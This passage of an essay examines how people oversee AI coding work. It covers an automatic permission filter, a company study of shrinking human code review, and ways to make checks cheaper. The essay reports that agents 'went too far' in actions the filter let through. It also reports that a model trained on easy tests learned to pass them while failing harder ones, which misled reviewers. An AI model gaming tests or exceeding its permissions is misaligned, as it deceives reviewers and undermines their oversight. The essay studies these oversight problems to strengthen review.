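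Anthropic makes a good case for careful human approval. It built an automatic filter to replace permission requests and tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. The filter let 17 per cent through. Anthropic concedes that the filter may be worse for people who read every request carefully, and advises against using it in place of human review where the stakes are high. The filter is still a large improvement for people who had switched the requests off altogether.

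### Code review at twice the output

Programmers can review an AI model's finished work instead of approving every step. At most software companies, a programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, which a colleague reads before the company merges the change. AI helps programmers write changes faster but doesn't give their colleagues more time to read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one company through this change. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

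| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer slightly more than doubled, although other things were changing at the company too. The researchers' main estimate is that AI increased output per developer by a factor of about 1.5. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5.

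For every 100 pull requests before, there were now about 310. The number that received a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more real reviewing. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without commenting.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly. A revert is one sign that a fault got past review. Programmers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is useful evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the company had begun merging many changes that obviously broke its products, its engineers would have had to undo them.

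The merge rate is weak evidence of the quality of review. A company could merge 85 per cent of its pull requests because reviewers read everything and find good work, or because they approve almost anything. A steady rate does show that the extra work reached the product instead of waiting in a queue.

Revert rates are more informative but depend on someone noticing the fault. Suppose 4 per cent of merged changes are faulty and engineers find and reverse half of them, giving a revert rate of 2 per cent. If faults rise to 6 per cent and engineers find only a third, the revert rate is still 2 per cent, but the share of merged changes with an undiscovered fault has risen from 2 to 4 per cent. Fewer people reading the code could cause both the rise in faults and the fall in detection.

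If the company merges three times as many changes and the fault rate stays at 2 per cent, its customers will encounter three times as many faults. Some problems also take longer to appear. Code that works today may be hard to change next year. Reviewing is one of the ways programmers learn how a colleague's part of the system works, so a team that reads less of its own code may have trouble repairing it in an emergency, as Bainbridge feared for operators who no longer ran their plants by hand.

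The missing reviews may not have been worth much. Half of all pull requests were already being approved without comment before the output grew, and those approvals may have caught few faults. The AI reviewers may also have caught faults that people would have missed. The flat rates fit this explanation as well as the more pessimistic one. The company could test which is closer to the truth by planting known faults in a sample of changes and counting how many get through.

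There is also some evidence that people still took AI-written work seriously. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those that the company labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to receive a human review. They drew about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first review.

Other studies suggest that the amount of human review varies between projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappeared when the study weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors produced it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written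 by a person with AI closed without explicit review. Those from people with little stake in the project went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. An ideal reviewer would normally check the work of people with little stake more carefully, unless their changes were much simpler.

### Making the check cheaper

If people have too little time to check everything, one response is to make each check quicker. Tests are the most familiar way to do this, because a computer can run thousands of them while the reviewer reads something else. If a fault shows up on one input in ten, three random tests will catch it 27 per cent of the time, and 34 will catch it 97 per cent of the time. The programming problems in Wen and colleagues' experiment came with an average of 34 tests each, but the students had time to write only a handful.

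The arithmetic assumes that the program has not adapted to the tests. Wen and colleagues trained their model on the two easiest tests for each problem, and it learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. A developer can therefore better protect the reviewer by keeping some tests out of training. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for being correct instead of for passing the easy checks, and it misled people far less often.

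A formal proof can go further, because it covers every input, not only those someone thought to try. A small checking program confirms each step, so the reviewer doesn't have to follow the argument or trust whoever wrote it. But the reviewer still has to read the statement that was proved, because a payment program proved never to crash could still send money to the wrong account.

AI can also help the reviewer directly, by criticising an answer or pointing to the lines most likely to be wrong. This would use people's attention much as the Swedish screening trial used the radiologists'. Wen and colleagues list several such methods, including debates between two models, but note that researchers have seldom tested them on errors that are actually misleading. The company that He and colleagues studied uses AI reviewers, but engineers are only beginning to measure how well such tools work. If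 the same model writes and reviews the code, it may miss its own errors, and the review would then add less than it appears to.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how closely, alongside their targets for output. They also advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. A spelling correction in a help page could then skip review, leaving reviewers more time for changes to code that moves customers' money.
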